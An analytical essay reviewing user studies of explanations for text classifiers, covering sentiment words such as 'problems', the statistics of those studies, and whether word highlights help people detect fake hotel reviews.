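One semantic answer was "heavy means sturdy". A lexical answer was that the past tense in "lasted" implies the product has stopped working. One pragmatic answer, "people don't tend to be happy if something just works", was very close to the researchers' own explanation of "fit". No display states this kind of reason, so participants had to supply it themselves, and they did so in fewer than one in 60 scenarios.

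Qu and colleagues regard the lexical and pragmatic answers as signs of more thoughtful, critical reasoning. They may be, but a participant who gave only a short example, such as "didn't fit my truck", might have reasoned the same way and seen no need to spell it out, especially as the instructions invited phrases.

The three answers that cited only the label share are also a poor guide to how many people relied on the chart. The question asked for uses of the word, so someone who had just read off the larger slice would still have tried to think of a use. Because the researchers pooled all six groups, this analysis can't show whether any display changed how people reasoned.

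### How reliable was the coding?

Deciding whether a scenario was valid took judgement. Three of the researchers wrote a coding guide, tried it on 30 lists of scenarios, revised it, and then independently coded 30 new lists. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.58. One of them coded everything else alone.

Kappa compares the coders' observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement they would reach by chance, *P*ₑ:

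$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qu and colleagues describe 0.58 as moderate, using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch that defines "moderate" as 0.4 to 0.6. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which uses the same scale, notes that Landis and Koch called these divisions completely arbitrary.

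The same kappa can correspond to different amounts of agreement. If the coders found half the scenarios valid, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean that two coders agreed 79% of the time. If they found 90% valid, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same kappa would mean they agreed 92% of the time. In an extreme case from *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, experts who checked health websites agreed almost 80% of the time on one criterion, yet kappa was −0.11 because one answer was much more common than the other. We therefore can't tell how worrying 0.58 is without knowing the share of valid scenarios among the 30 lists.

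Random coding errors would make the displays look less effective than they were. Suppose that 60% of scenarios are truly valid in one group and 80% in another, and that the coder gets one in ten wrong. The coded shares would be 58% and 74%, so a real difference of 20 points would shrink to 16.

Coding errors would be more serious if they favoured one group. The only coder had helped design the displays, and the paper doesn't mention whether the coder could see which display each participant had used. Hiding that information would have been an easy precaution, and having a second person code a larger sample would have given a better estimate of the error rate.

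### Confidence, trust and effort

After the fourth word, participants saw their own judgements beside the classifier's. They then rated statements from 1 to 7 about whether they agreed with the system's judgements, understood them, found the tools helpful, and trusted the system to predict sentiment. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire on ease of use, and the NASA-TLX, which has six questions on workload.

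Both combinations significantly raised ratings for agreement, understanding, helpfulness, trust and usability. The pie chart alone did not significantly improve any of these ratings. According to Qu and colleagues, no single display improved both how well people understood the words and what they thought of the system.

People gave these ratings after learning whether the classifier's judgements matched their own. Someone who matched it on all four words will naturally say that they agree with it, so a high agreement rating may partly reflect accuracy. But the distribution group was also more accurate than the baseline group, and its ratings were not significantly better. Being right doesn't seem to have been enough to raise the ratings, and people apparently also wanted to see how customers used the word.

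The helpfulness ratings are the hardest to interpret. The baseline group had no tools, so it is unclear what its members were rating when they judged how helpful the tools were, and scoring higher than that group means little. Comparing the five displays with one another would have been more informative.

Confidence stayed close to the middle of the scale in every group, even where accuracy improved. This may be partly because the first confidence question covered two tasks, choosing the sentiment and listing scenarios. Someone who saw a pie chart might feel sure that "fit" was negative but have no idea why, and so answer 3. Separate questions could have shown whether the chart made people more confident about the sentiment but not about the reason for it.

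Qu and colleagues found no significant effect on workload and conclude that the displays improved performance without increasing workload. But their data can't rule out an increase. With 50 people in each group and one answer per person, an observed difference has to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, and the study would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

The workload questions also had little in common with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.91 for the usability scale but only 0.45 for workload. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r̄*, the standard formula is

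$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

The ten usability questions had an alpha of 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.50 between questions. The six workload questions had an alpha of 0.45, which implies about 0.12. Qu and colleagues therefore averaged the usability answers but analysed each workload question separately. This was the right choice, but single questions are noisier than an average, which makes an increase in workload harder to detect.

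Time is a more direct measure of effort. Every group except the distribution group took significantly longer than the baseline group on the sentiment question, and the examples group also took longer overall. Still, participants can't have read very much. The scales on the time charts end at 100 seconds for the sentiment question and 250 seconds for all the questions about a word, and most people could read only about eight 50-word reviews in 100 seconds. Participants received the same $6 whether or not they were careful, so they had little reason to read more. The weak results for examples may therefore reflect skimming more than what a motivated user could learn from the same reviews.

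### Which words did the displays help with?

Because each person judged four words, the researchers used a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that some people are better at the task than others. For whether a person *i* judges a word *j* correctly, it has roughly this form:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_{g(i)} + u_i$$

Here β₀ is the log-odds of a correct answer in the baseline group, β with the subscript *g*(*i*) is the effect of the display that the person's group saw, and *u*ᵢ is an adjustment for that person. The model has no term for the word. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for a credit-limit task, adjusted for each test question as well as each participant, so that unusually easy or hard questions would not be mistaken for a general effect.

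Leaving out the words shouldn't favour any display in this experiment, because all the groups judged the same words. A bigger problem is that only one person in each group saw each word. If the person with the pie chart got "fit" right and the person with the patterns got it wrong, either the display or the person could be the reason. The experiment can estimate how well a display works on average across 200 words, but not how well it works for "fit".

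Average accuracy could hide differences between kinds of words. Some of the 200 words contradicted people's expectations, as "problems" does, while others suggested no clear sentiment. If baseline accuracy were 30% for the contradictory words and 70% for an equal number of others, a display that raised the first figure to 70% and left the second unchanged would raise overall accuracy from 50% to 70%. A display that helped equally with every word could produce the same overall gain. A designer would want to know which had happened, because in the first case the display is worth showing only for contradictory words. Qu and colleagues had BART's score for every word and could have split the results by kind of word, but they report only the overall figures.

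### Are two displays better than one?

Qu and colleagues call the combinations the best approach, and cite earlier studies in which people also understood a model better with several tools than with one. In their own study, the combinations differed significantly from the baseline on more measures than the single displays did. But that result doesn't directly compare the combinations with the single displays.

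The statistician Andrew Gelman described the error in *the difference* (2005). If one effect is significant and another is not, the difference between them may well not be significant. A later post on the same blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that this can happen even when the *p*-values are far apart. A result with *p* = .2, which most researchers would dismiss, is 1.28 standard errors from zero, and one with *p* = .005, which most would consider strong, is 2.81. The gap is only 1.53 standard errors. If the results come from two separate experiments of the same size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

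In the 2024 experiment both displays share a baseline group, which changes the arithmetic slightly. The baseline drops out when one effect is subtracted from the other, so with groups of equal size the difference between two displays has about the same standard error as each display's difference from the baseline. On the evidence score, the patterns group was 1.91 standard errors above the baseline (*p* = .056). Suppose that the patterns + distribution group was 3.29 standard errors above it, which would be *p* = .001. The direct comparison would then be

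$$z \approx 3.29 - 1.91 = 1.38$$

which gives *p* = .17. Even a combination with an excellent result against the baseline would not be significantly better than the patterns alone. For that, its own *p* would have to be about .0001.

The case for combining displays is even weaker for sentiment judgements, because the pie chart alone led to a significant improvement. The combinations may have helped more than the chart, or the chart may account for all of the improvement. The case is stronger for people's opinions of the system, where both combinations improved all five ratings and the chart alone improved none, but again no test directly compared the combinations with the chart.

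The number of tests also calls for some caution. Five displays and 19 measures gave 95 comparisons with the baseline, and about five of them would be significant by chance if no display had any effect. Qu and colleagues mention no correction for this. At least 28 were significant, far too many for chance to be a likely explanation of the overall pattern, but an isolated result such as the evidence score for examples could easily be due to chance. The comparisons are also not independent, because they share a baseline group. If the 50 people in that group happened to be a little worse at the task than average, all five displays would look better than they are.

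Larger groups would help with most of these problems. *Explanation Navigator*, which also had six groups, calculated that it needed about 53 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Qu and colleagues' groups of 50 are close to that, but the difference between two useful displays is likely to be smaller than the difference between a display and nothing, and so harder to detect. Qu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 300 participants. This is common in the field. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues of 220 user studies, most of which gave no reason for their sample size.

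Researchers could learn more from the existing data than the published analysis reports. Since the six groups cover every combination of chart and text, a researcher could compare all 150 people who had the pie chart with all 150 who did not. For sentiment judgements, this would cut the standard error from about 5 percentage points to about 3. The same analysis could test whether the chart adds more when people also have reviews or phrases, which a designer needs to know when choosing between one display and two. The results would still be slightly unclear, because some of the chart's apparent benefit might come from the counts in the combined versions. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) briefly describes a later experiment with 220 people, but it doesn't resolve these questions because it tested written explanations of fake reviews instead of these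 displays.

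## Do users understand the evidence or only accept it?

In the 2024 experiment, people who saw only the pie chart became better at telling which sentiment a word predicts and more often accepted the word as strong evidence. But they were not significantly better at describing how a customer would use the word. In a statement about possible harms of their work, Qu and colleagues therefore warn that numbers alone can lead people to accept a word as strongly predictive without understanding why, and so to assume that a model is doing the right thing.

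The warning is plausible, but accepting a number isn't always a failure. If 60% of the reviews with "problems" are positive and the training data are balanced, a user who concludes that the word predicts positive reviews has reasoned correctly, even without knowing why it does. But the user can't conclude from this that the system should rely on the word, since an artefact such as "posting" can have an even more lopsided chart.

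Numbers can also impress people who don't understand them. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes a study in which three robots explained the same moves in different ways, one by showing only numbers from its calculations. People with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, even though they couldn't interpret them. This is probably not the main risk with a pie chart, which is much easier to read. In the 2024 experiment, the pie chart alone did not significantly raise people's trust in the system or their ratings of how well they understood it. They seem to have taken the answer from the chart and known that they had no explanation for it, which is less worrying than wrongly believing that they had one.

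### Separating judgement from willingness to say yes

The experiment counted every word as sound evidence, so someone who picked the larger slice of every pie chart and always answered "yes" would have scored almost perfectly on both the sentiment question and the evidence question without thinking about language. Rejecting a word was always counted as wrong, so judging the words more carefully could only lower a participant's score.

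Suppose a different test has 100 sound words and 100 unsound ones, whose weights come from artefacts. User A accepts all 200. User B accepts 80 of the sound words and 20 of the unsound ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound words accepted (hit rate) | 100% | 80% |
| Unsound words accepted (false-alarm rate) | 100% | 20% |
| Correct answers on all 200 words | 50% | 80% |
| d′ | 0 | 1.68 |

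The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people can tell two kinds of things apart. It compares the hit rate *H* with the false-alarm rate *F*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about +0.84 for 0.8 and about −0.84 for 0.2, so User B's d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. User A's rates are both 1, for which *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of accepted words and 1 to each total. Both rates then become 100.5/101, so User A's d′ is 0. User A can't tell sound words from unsound ones, but a test with only the sound words would rank User A first, with 100% against User B's 80%.

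A display could also raise scores on such a test just by making people more willing to say yes. For example, a user might accept 50% of the sound words and 16% of the unsound ones without a display, and 84% and 50% with it. The user's d′ is 0.99 both times, so the display hasn't improved the user's judgement. A researcher who tested only the sound words would see acceptance rise from 50% to 84% and might well call the display a success. Some of the higher evidence scores in the 2024 experiment could have the same cause.

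### What people read into an explanation

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red at random strengths. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They could leave comments, but nobody asked them to explain why the word mattered. Qu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people make up wrong reasons for puzzling explanations, but it measured only how important participants thought the words were.

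The shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should have. But for the same shading, people gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative tone than to fairly neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues infer that participants partly answered an easier question, which was how important the word would be to them. One participant rated a full stop only 3 because it was unclear why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". In a German version about fact checking, with 25 participants, many comments also mixed people's own opinions with what the shading showed. But a later study with 60 people, which used real importance scores instead of random ones, found no significant effect of tone.

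People's own beliefs can distort how they read even a simple highlight, though it's unclear by how much. With counterintuitive words, this could make users less likely to accept the evidence. A user who thinks "minutes" has nothing to do with sentiment may underrate its importance to the classifier even when the highlight is correct.

Explanations can also change what people believe about the world outside the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people in total, who advised a friend called Tom on how to earn more. Some learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Others also received an explanation for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

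People who received the explanations were more willing to recommend such changes in the hope of raising Tom's salary than people who saw only the prediction. Yet their belief that the factors predict salary was not significantly stronger. The explanations apparently changed their beliefs about causes but not about correlations. In the second experiment, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which don't have to be causes. With the note, people who saw the explanations were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only the prediction.

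People are more likely to read causation into statements about what would have happened than into a pie chart, so the result may not carry over to the displays for words. But users of those displays could make the same mistake. For example, a seller who learns that "minutes" predicts five-star reviews of car parts might add "installs in minutes" to every product page. If a part takes an hour to install, the phrase will probably lead to worse reviews. Adding a short note like the one Tešić and Hahn tested would take a designer almost no effort.

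People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original studies, people rated their understanding of things such as crossbows lower after trying to explain them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations, with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowdworkers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each detail about the borrower had contributed to the prediction.

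In a study by Chromik and colleagues, participants rated their own understanding lower after they were tested on it. The researchers suggest that people who know which details mattered in a few cases may feel they know how the model treats every case. The drop is a good reason to distrust ratings that people give before they have had to use what they learned. It doesn't prove that the first ratings were too high, because a hard test can also shake the confidence of people who understood quite well.

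In the 2024 experiment, both combinations of displays raised people's ratings of their understanding. An illusion of understanding may have contributed to this. But participants listed uses for four words and compared their judgements with the classifier's before they gave any ratings. Trying to explain something usually weakens this illusion, so the ratings are probably more trustworthy than most.

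### Can explanations help people reject errors?

Three years before their study of counterintuitive words, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) asked 200 people to check the genres that classifiers had assigned to films based on plot summaries. In this experiment, reported in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, each film had two or three predicted genres, and in half the cases at least one was wrong. Participants judged ten films with each of four interfaces. One had no explanation, one showed how confident the system was in each genre, one highlighted the sentences that had most influenced its predictions, and one had both features.

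Because half the cases were wrong, the false-alarm rate is twice the overall rate of agreement minus the hit rate. The last two columns follow from the published averages, so the d′ values are only approximate:

| Interface | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.7% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 0.48 |
| Confidence values | 57.7% | 82.0% | 66.6% | 0.49 |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 80.0% | 59.4% | 0.60 |
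| Both | 62.2% | 83.1% | 58.9% | 0.73 |

Only the interface with both features made people significantly more accurate than they were with no explanation. Most of the gain came from people rejecting more wrong predictions, while the hit rate hardly changed. So explanations can improve judgement without just making people agree with the classifier more often.

The improvement was modest. Even with both features, people accepted about 59% of the wrong predictions, although they knew the system made mistakes. (Qu and colleagues report about 40%, but this seems to be the share of accepted predictions that were wrong.) The benefit was larger for some difficult genres. Accuracy on films the system had labelled as period pieces rose from 38% to 52%, perhaps because the highlighted sentences helped people work out what the label meant.

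One of the errors resembles the problem with single words. The system assigned a film to the crime genre, and the sentence it highlighted most strongly was about an insurance agent. The word "agent" probably caused the mistake. A person who reads the sentence can see this immediately, just as someone who sees "posting" in a message header can tell that it has little to do with atheism.

A smaller study suggests that people can feel much better informed without becoming much more accurate. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) had 30 people decide whether medical articles belonged to the topics that a classifier had assigned. Half the assignments were wrong. Participants were right 63% of the time with confidence values and highlighted sentences, and 60% without them. The difference was not significant, but with 30 people the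 study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in the film experiment. Participants' average ratings on 7-point scales rose from 3.70 to 5.17 for their confidence and from 3.28 to 5.33 for how understandable the predictions were.

The interviews afterwards showed how the features led people into mistakes. Some participants accepted a wrong topic because the system's confidence was high and the highlighted sentences contained the right keywords. They didn't check whether those sentences described the article's main subject or something else, such as an idea for future research. Others ignored important sentences because they weren't highlighted. Two participants described rejecting a correct topic only because the system's confidence was close to 60%.

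But 25 of the 30 participants also reported using the highlights to question the system. In one case, a highlighted sentence contained relevant keywords but was about future research, which helped explain why the system was wrong. Such a highlight can therefore help people who read the whole sentence but mislead those who only look for keywords. Displays for counterintuitive words carry a similar risk, since a user who sees "no more problems" at the top of a list may stop reading there.

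The kind of explanation may also affect how easily people notice errors. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI system to predict incomes and classify biographies. Some explanations showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Others showed two similar training examples, with the system's prediction and the correct answer for each. The feature explanations increased overreliance, meaning people more often followed the system when it was wrong. The examples reduced overreliance, and people who had them did better than people alone or the system alone.

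Participants overrode the system mainly because they had a strong view of their own about the answer, saw that the system had relied on a feature that shouldn't count, or knew enough about AI's limits to doubt the prediction. Chen and colleagues concluded that examples interfered less with people's own thinking and gave them a better sense of when a prediction was unreliable.

These results are encouraging for the use of training texts, but they come from a small group in which 42% considered themselves machine learning experts. Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples worked less well than feature explanations. Their own examples were cases similar to the one being judged, while the display for counterintuitive words shows reviews that share a single word and leaves out the classifier's predictions. Adding those predictions would be a simple improvement,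 because a user might then notice that the classifier gets "no more problems" right but sometimes misclassifies "constant problems" as praise.

### Is it enough to name a use of the word?

The best evidence that the displays do more than make users agree with the system comes from the scenarios people listed. The phrases significantly improved people's scores for listing valid scenarios, both with and without the pie chart. Greater willingness to accept the system's evidence would not explain this improvement, because people had to come up with the scenarios themselves rather than click "yes".

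The test could still count a scenario as valid if the participant chose the wrong sentiment or copied the scenario from the display. Qu and colleagues could fix the first problem with their existing data by counting a scenario as valid only if the participant also chose the right sentiment.

The other limitation, which is harder to remove, is that a real use of a word is not necessarily the reason for its weight. In the earlier example of the seller's template, a participant who wrote "no more problems" would have given a valid scenario but been wrong about where the weight came from.

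One way to prevent such misreadings is to pair explanations deliberately. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose that designers first list what an explanation tells users and what it leaves out, especially anything users are likely to fill in wrongly. They then choose a second explanation to cover those gaps. It should add something new, possibly at a different level of detail, and repeat little of the first, but the two need enough in common for users to connect them. Xuan and colleagues express the benefit of adding explanation *Y* to explanation *X* as

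$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount that the two explanations share. If *Y* contained ten units of information and shared eight of them with *X*, it would add only two. There is no standard unit for any of this, so the formula is more useful as a way to think about a design than as something to calculate.

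By these standards, the pie chart and the phrases complement each other, because they give different information about the same word and the same two labels. But Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their framework on users, and two explanations can miss the same fact. In the pneumonia data, for example, neither the death rates of asthmatics nor a list of typical patients would necessarily reveal that hospitals had sent asthmatics straight to intensive care.

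### A test with planted artefacts

A more decisive experiment would mix sound words with deliberately unsound ones. Liu and Yang used planted flaws to test how well GPT-6 Astra could audit medical models, and the same approach should work with people. Researchers could add a template containing a neutral word to many positive reviews, or reverse the star ratings in a batch of reviews that share an unusual word. If they did this in both the training and test data, the unsound words could pass an ablation test just as the sound ones do. They could check the sound words on reviews from another website.

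Each unsound word would need a matching sound word with a similar pie chart and BART score. Otherwise, participants could do well by rejecting every word with a lopsided chart, or every word that looked odd.

The questions would have to separate what a word predicts from whether a system should use it. Researchers could ask participants which label the word predicts in these reviews, whether a system should rely on it for reviews from elsewhere, and why. For a planted word, the correct answers to the first two questions would be its label in the data and "no". Because the researchers would know which words were faulty, they would also avoid a difficulty described in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026). In that study of 32 people, detailed descriptions of training data raised trust and perceived understanding more than summaries did. Anik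 and Bunt tried to check whether participants actually understood more by having them criticise the systems, but participants drew different conclusions from the same information, and many of these were defensible.

Such an experiment would not need many people. Suppose that one display gives people a d′ of 0.5 and another gives them 1.0. If all the answers were independent, about 210 judgements of sound words and 210 of unsound words in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty people per group, each judging ten words of each kind, would provide 500 of each. That leaves a reasonable margin, which is needed because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and some words are harder than others.

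Since the sound and unsound words would have matching pie charts, people who saw only the chart should be no better at telling them apart than people who saw nothing. If they accepted more words of both kinds, that would confirm the warning about superficial acceptance. The text displays could help more, but probably not equally for every fault. If 900 of 1,000 positive reviews contained a seller's template, about 22 of the 25 positive examples would include it, and most readers would notice. The mined phrases might leave the template out, so people who saw the phrases could do worse on these words than people who saw the full reviews, even though the phrases worked better for judging sentiment in 2024. Reversed ratings should also be easier to spot in full reviews, where users would find one-star reviews full of praise.

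## Do explanations help when people have little intuition, as with fake reviews?

Someone who doubts that "problems" predicts positive reviews can check by thinking of the phrase "no problems". People can't check words this way for fake reviews, because they can hardly tell them from genuine ones. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, gave people hotel reviews and asked which were fake. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance, while a simple classifier that weighs single words was right 87% of the time.

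Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues overrode wrong predictions because of their own view of the answer, their idea of which words should count, or their general doubts about AI. Most people who judge fake reviews have no reliable view of the answer and no idea which words should count. They are left with general doubts, which don't help them decide which predictions to reject.

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) distinguish classifiers that emulate human judgement from those that discover patterns people don't know. Classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative are close to the first kind, and those that detect fake reviews are close to the second.

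The displays from the 2024 sentiment study would probably work less well with fake reviews. A pie chart could still show that most reviews with a certain word are fake, but 25 fake and 25 genuine reviews would look much alike to most readers. The phrase-mining program would work even less well, because it keeps only phrases that a language model rates as clearly belonging to one label, and a phrase like "our trip to Chicago" doesn't sound fake.

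### Why "Chicago" marks a fake review

Lai and Tan used Myle Ott and colleagues' collection of 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid crowdworkers wrote the fakes by imagining a stay. In classifiers trained on these reviews, "Chicago" is one of the strongest signs of a fake.

Researchers have given two reasons why fake reviews tend to name the city. Lai and colleagues think that people who imagine a visit name the city because they have no specific places to mention. Qu and colleagues (2025) suggest that fake reviews promote the brand by giving the hotel's full name, which often includes the city. Both reasons are plausible, and a researcher could test them by counting where "Chicago" appears. If Qu and colleagues are right, it should mostly appear next to the name of a hotel. If Lai and colleagues are right, it should appear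 in phrases like "my stay in Chicago", in reviews that name few streets or landmarks.

The genuine and fake reviews also came from different groups of people writing for different purposes, so some of the differences between them may have nothing to do with deception. For example, a crowdworker who has just read an assignment about a Chicago hotel may be more likely to repeat the city's name.

The word "Chicago" is certainly a poor guide to fake reviews of hotels outside Chicago. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, it could be a real traveller's comparison with another trip. But the habit of naming the city in fake reviews may be more general. When Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, city names were again among the strongest signs of a fake. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the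 Chicago reviews, but it could still be a quirk of crowdworkers, who wrote the fakes in both collections.

AI may now write many fake reviews. *MAiDE-up!* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2025) presents 10,000 genuine hotel reviews and 10,000 written by AI, in ten languages. Anyone who wants to teach people that fake reviews overuse the city's name would have to check whether AI-written reviews do too.

### Judging the review or following the classifier

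Lai and Tan's classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a positive or negative weight, as logistic regression does. They tested people on 320 reviews that were kept out of its training. Each group had 80 participants, and each participant saw three practice reviews before judging 20 others.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
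| The label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and the ten most important words, shaded by importance | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Other groups saw explanations without the label. Highlighting the ten most important words produced a small but significant improvement over no help, while showing two similar training reviews did not. The highlights showed that a word mattered but not which label it favoured. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small improvement depended on the practice reviews. One of these was a fake review that used "my" many times, and a participant described looking for "my" and "I" in the reviews that followed.

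The label helped much more, but people can gain from a label without understanding anything. Suppose that someone follows the classifier on a share *t* of the reviews, and does so equally often whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy will be

$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1-t)$$

because they are right when they follow a correct label or reject a wrong one. People who saw the label and the shaded words followed the classifier on 78.7% of the reviews. At that rate, indiscriminate following would give an accuracy of 71.2%, and they actually scored 72.5%. So the shading may have persuaded people to follow a good classifier more often, but they were barely better than chance at knowing when to follow it.

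People who saw the label with randomly chosen words shaded also followed the classifier significantly more often than people who saw the label alone, on 73.4% of the reviews. The real shading raised the rate by another five percentage points, so the choice of words had some effect, but much of the increase apparently came from seeing an explanation of any kind.

When Lai and Tan told participants, falsely, that the classifier was about 50% accurate, they followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. With two equally common labels, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered the rate at which participants followed it by about ten points, to roughly the rate among people told nothing. An interface that reports accuracy should probably use this format.

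People are often less accurate than they could be because they don't follow a good system enough. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* describes an experiment that paired people with a system that was right 90% of the time on its own. Together they were right only 76% of the time. The researchers suggest this happened partly because people overestimate their ability to spot lies. Overconfidence doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty with hotel reviews, where about 40% of Lai and Tan's participants underestimated how well they had done and only 18% overestimated it.

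Letting the classifier decide could be more accurate, but Lai and Tan object that nobody should give a government the power to block people's writing automatically, and that a person should make the final decision in such cases. Many readers also see reviews on websites that offer no classifier. An explanation is most useful to these readers, and to the people making final decisions, if it teaches them something they can apply themselves.

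### Teaching people the patterns first

Lai and colleagues tried to do this with short tutorials. One was a list of guidelines they based on published research on fake reviews. According to the list, fake reviews tend to dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and to use more superlatives. Genuine reviews tend to be more concrete, especially about space, with words like "small", "bathroom" and "location".

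In the other tutorials, people judged ten training reviews. After each answer, they saw the correct label, the classifier's label and the ten most important words, with those favouring "genuine" in green and those favouring "fake" in red. Some people got random reviews. For others, an algorithm called SP-LIME chose a set of reviews that covered as many important words as possible, scoring each set *S* as

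$$\text{coverage}(S) = \sum_{j \text{ highlighted in } S} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the importance of word *j* in training review *i*. A word counts once if at least one chosen review highlights it, and words that matter in many reviews count more. For example, a word with an importance of 0.2 in each of 50 reviews adds √10, or about 3.2, while a word with the same importance in only two reviews adds about 0.6. A third method used spaced repetition, an idea from research on learning. It counted a word only if the word came up again at least three reviews later, so that people would meet "Chicago" more than once.

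The first experiment had 480 participants in six groups, who received no help from the classifier after the tutorial. Accuracy was around 60% after every type of tutorial. Only the guidelines and the random examples improved accuracy significantly compared with no tutorial. Lai and colleagues had predicted that carefully chosen examples would work better than random ones, but they found no significant difference.

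People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to how well the tutorials worked. About 90% of those who got both the guidelines and the spaced examples found the training useful, the highest share of any group, but they were not significantly more accurate than people with no training (*p* = .10).

Interviews with 16 engineering students help explain the small gains. All 12 who had seen example reviews were confused about why particular words indicated a fake review, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Students who had read the guidelines remembered some but said there were too many to keep in mind.

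In a second experiment with 480 people, everyone took the combined tutorial, and most then had help while judging the reviews. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy, but red and green highlights raised it to about 70%. Adding the classifier's label, its stated accuracy and the guidelines did not significantly improve people's accuracy further. Lai and colleagues conclude that people who have taken a tutorial can do well with coloured words alone, which leaves more of the decision to them.

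This conclusion seems too generous, because the colours nearly give away the label. In one of the study's examples, seven of the ten highlighted words are red, including "Chicago", "my" and "I", and the classifier's label is "fake". Anyone can guess the label by counting the colours, which would also explain why adding it made so little difference.

About 8% of the people shown red and green highlights scored higher than the classifier on their 20 reviews, compared with 0.4% in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI might eventually do better together than AI alone. But someone who copied the classifier on 19 reviews and contradicted it on one random review would beat it about 14% of the time, since it was wrong on 13.7% of the test reviews. Luck could explain most of these successes.

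A third experiment compared highlights from the simple classifier with highlights from BERT, a neural language model that was more accurate on this task (90.9% against 86.3%). People did significantly better with the simple classifier's highlights, though this may not hold for methods of finding BERT's important words other than the two that Lai and colleagues used.

After all three experiments, Lai and colleagues argued that highlighting a word is not enough and that tutorials also need to explain why the word matters. They saw no easy way to automate these explanations and suggested that people propose theories and test them on the classifier.

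### Turning words into descriptions of habits

Five years later, Qu and colleagues gave the job of proposing theories to language models. They wanted to turn words such as "Chicago" into "language phenomena", meaning descriptions of how people write genuine or fake reviews. Their method has two stages, conjecture and validation:

1. They divided the 1,600 Chicago reviews into ten parts and trained ten logistic regression classifiers, each time leaving out a different part for testing. The average F1 score was 0.88.
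2. From each classifier they took the 25 words that most strongly predicted each label. They kept only words that made the list all ten times and passed a statistical test, which left 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for fakes.
3. They gave a language model all 30 words and asked it to identify habits of language that might lie behind them.
4. They had the same language model classify the reviews, once with its descriptions in the prompt and once without them. The second prompt did not include the 30 words.

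Four language models took part, and together their answers came to nine descriptions, including these:

| Predictive words | Conjectured habit |
|---|---|
| location, street, river, Michigan | Genuine reviews refer to real places near the hotel |
| small, quiet, bathroom, floor | Genuine reviews describe features that someone could check |
| hotel, Chicago, millennium | Fakes use general terms and well-known place or brand names |
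| husband, vacation, staying | Fakes invent a family story to seem believable |

These descriptions are much easier to understand than the bare words, but they aren't always easy to apply. "Michigan" and "Chicago" are both place names, yet they point to opposite labels, and a review that mentions Millennium Park seems to fit both the first description and the third.

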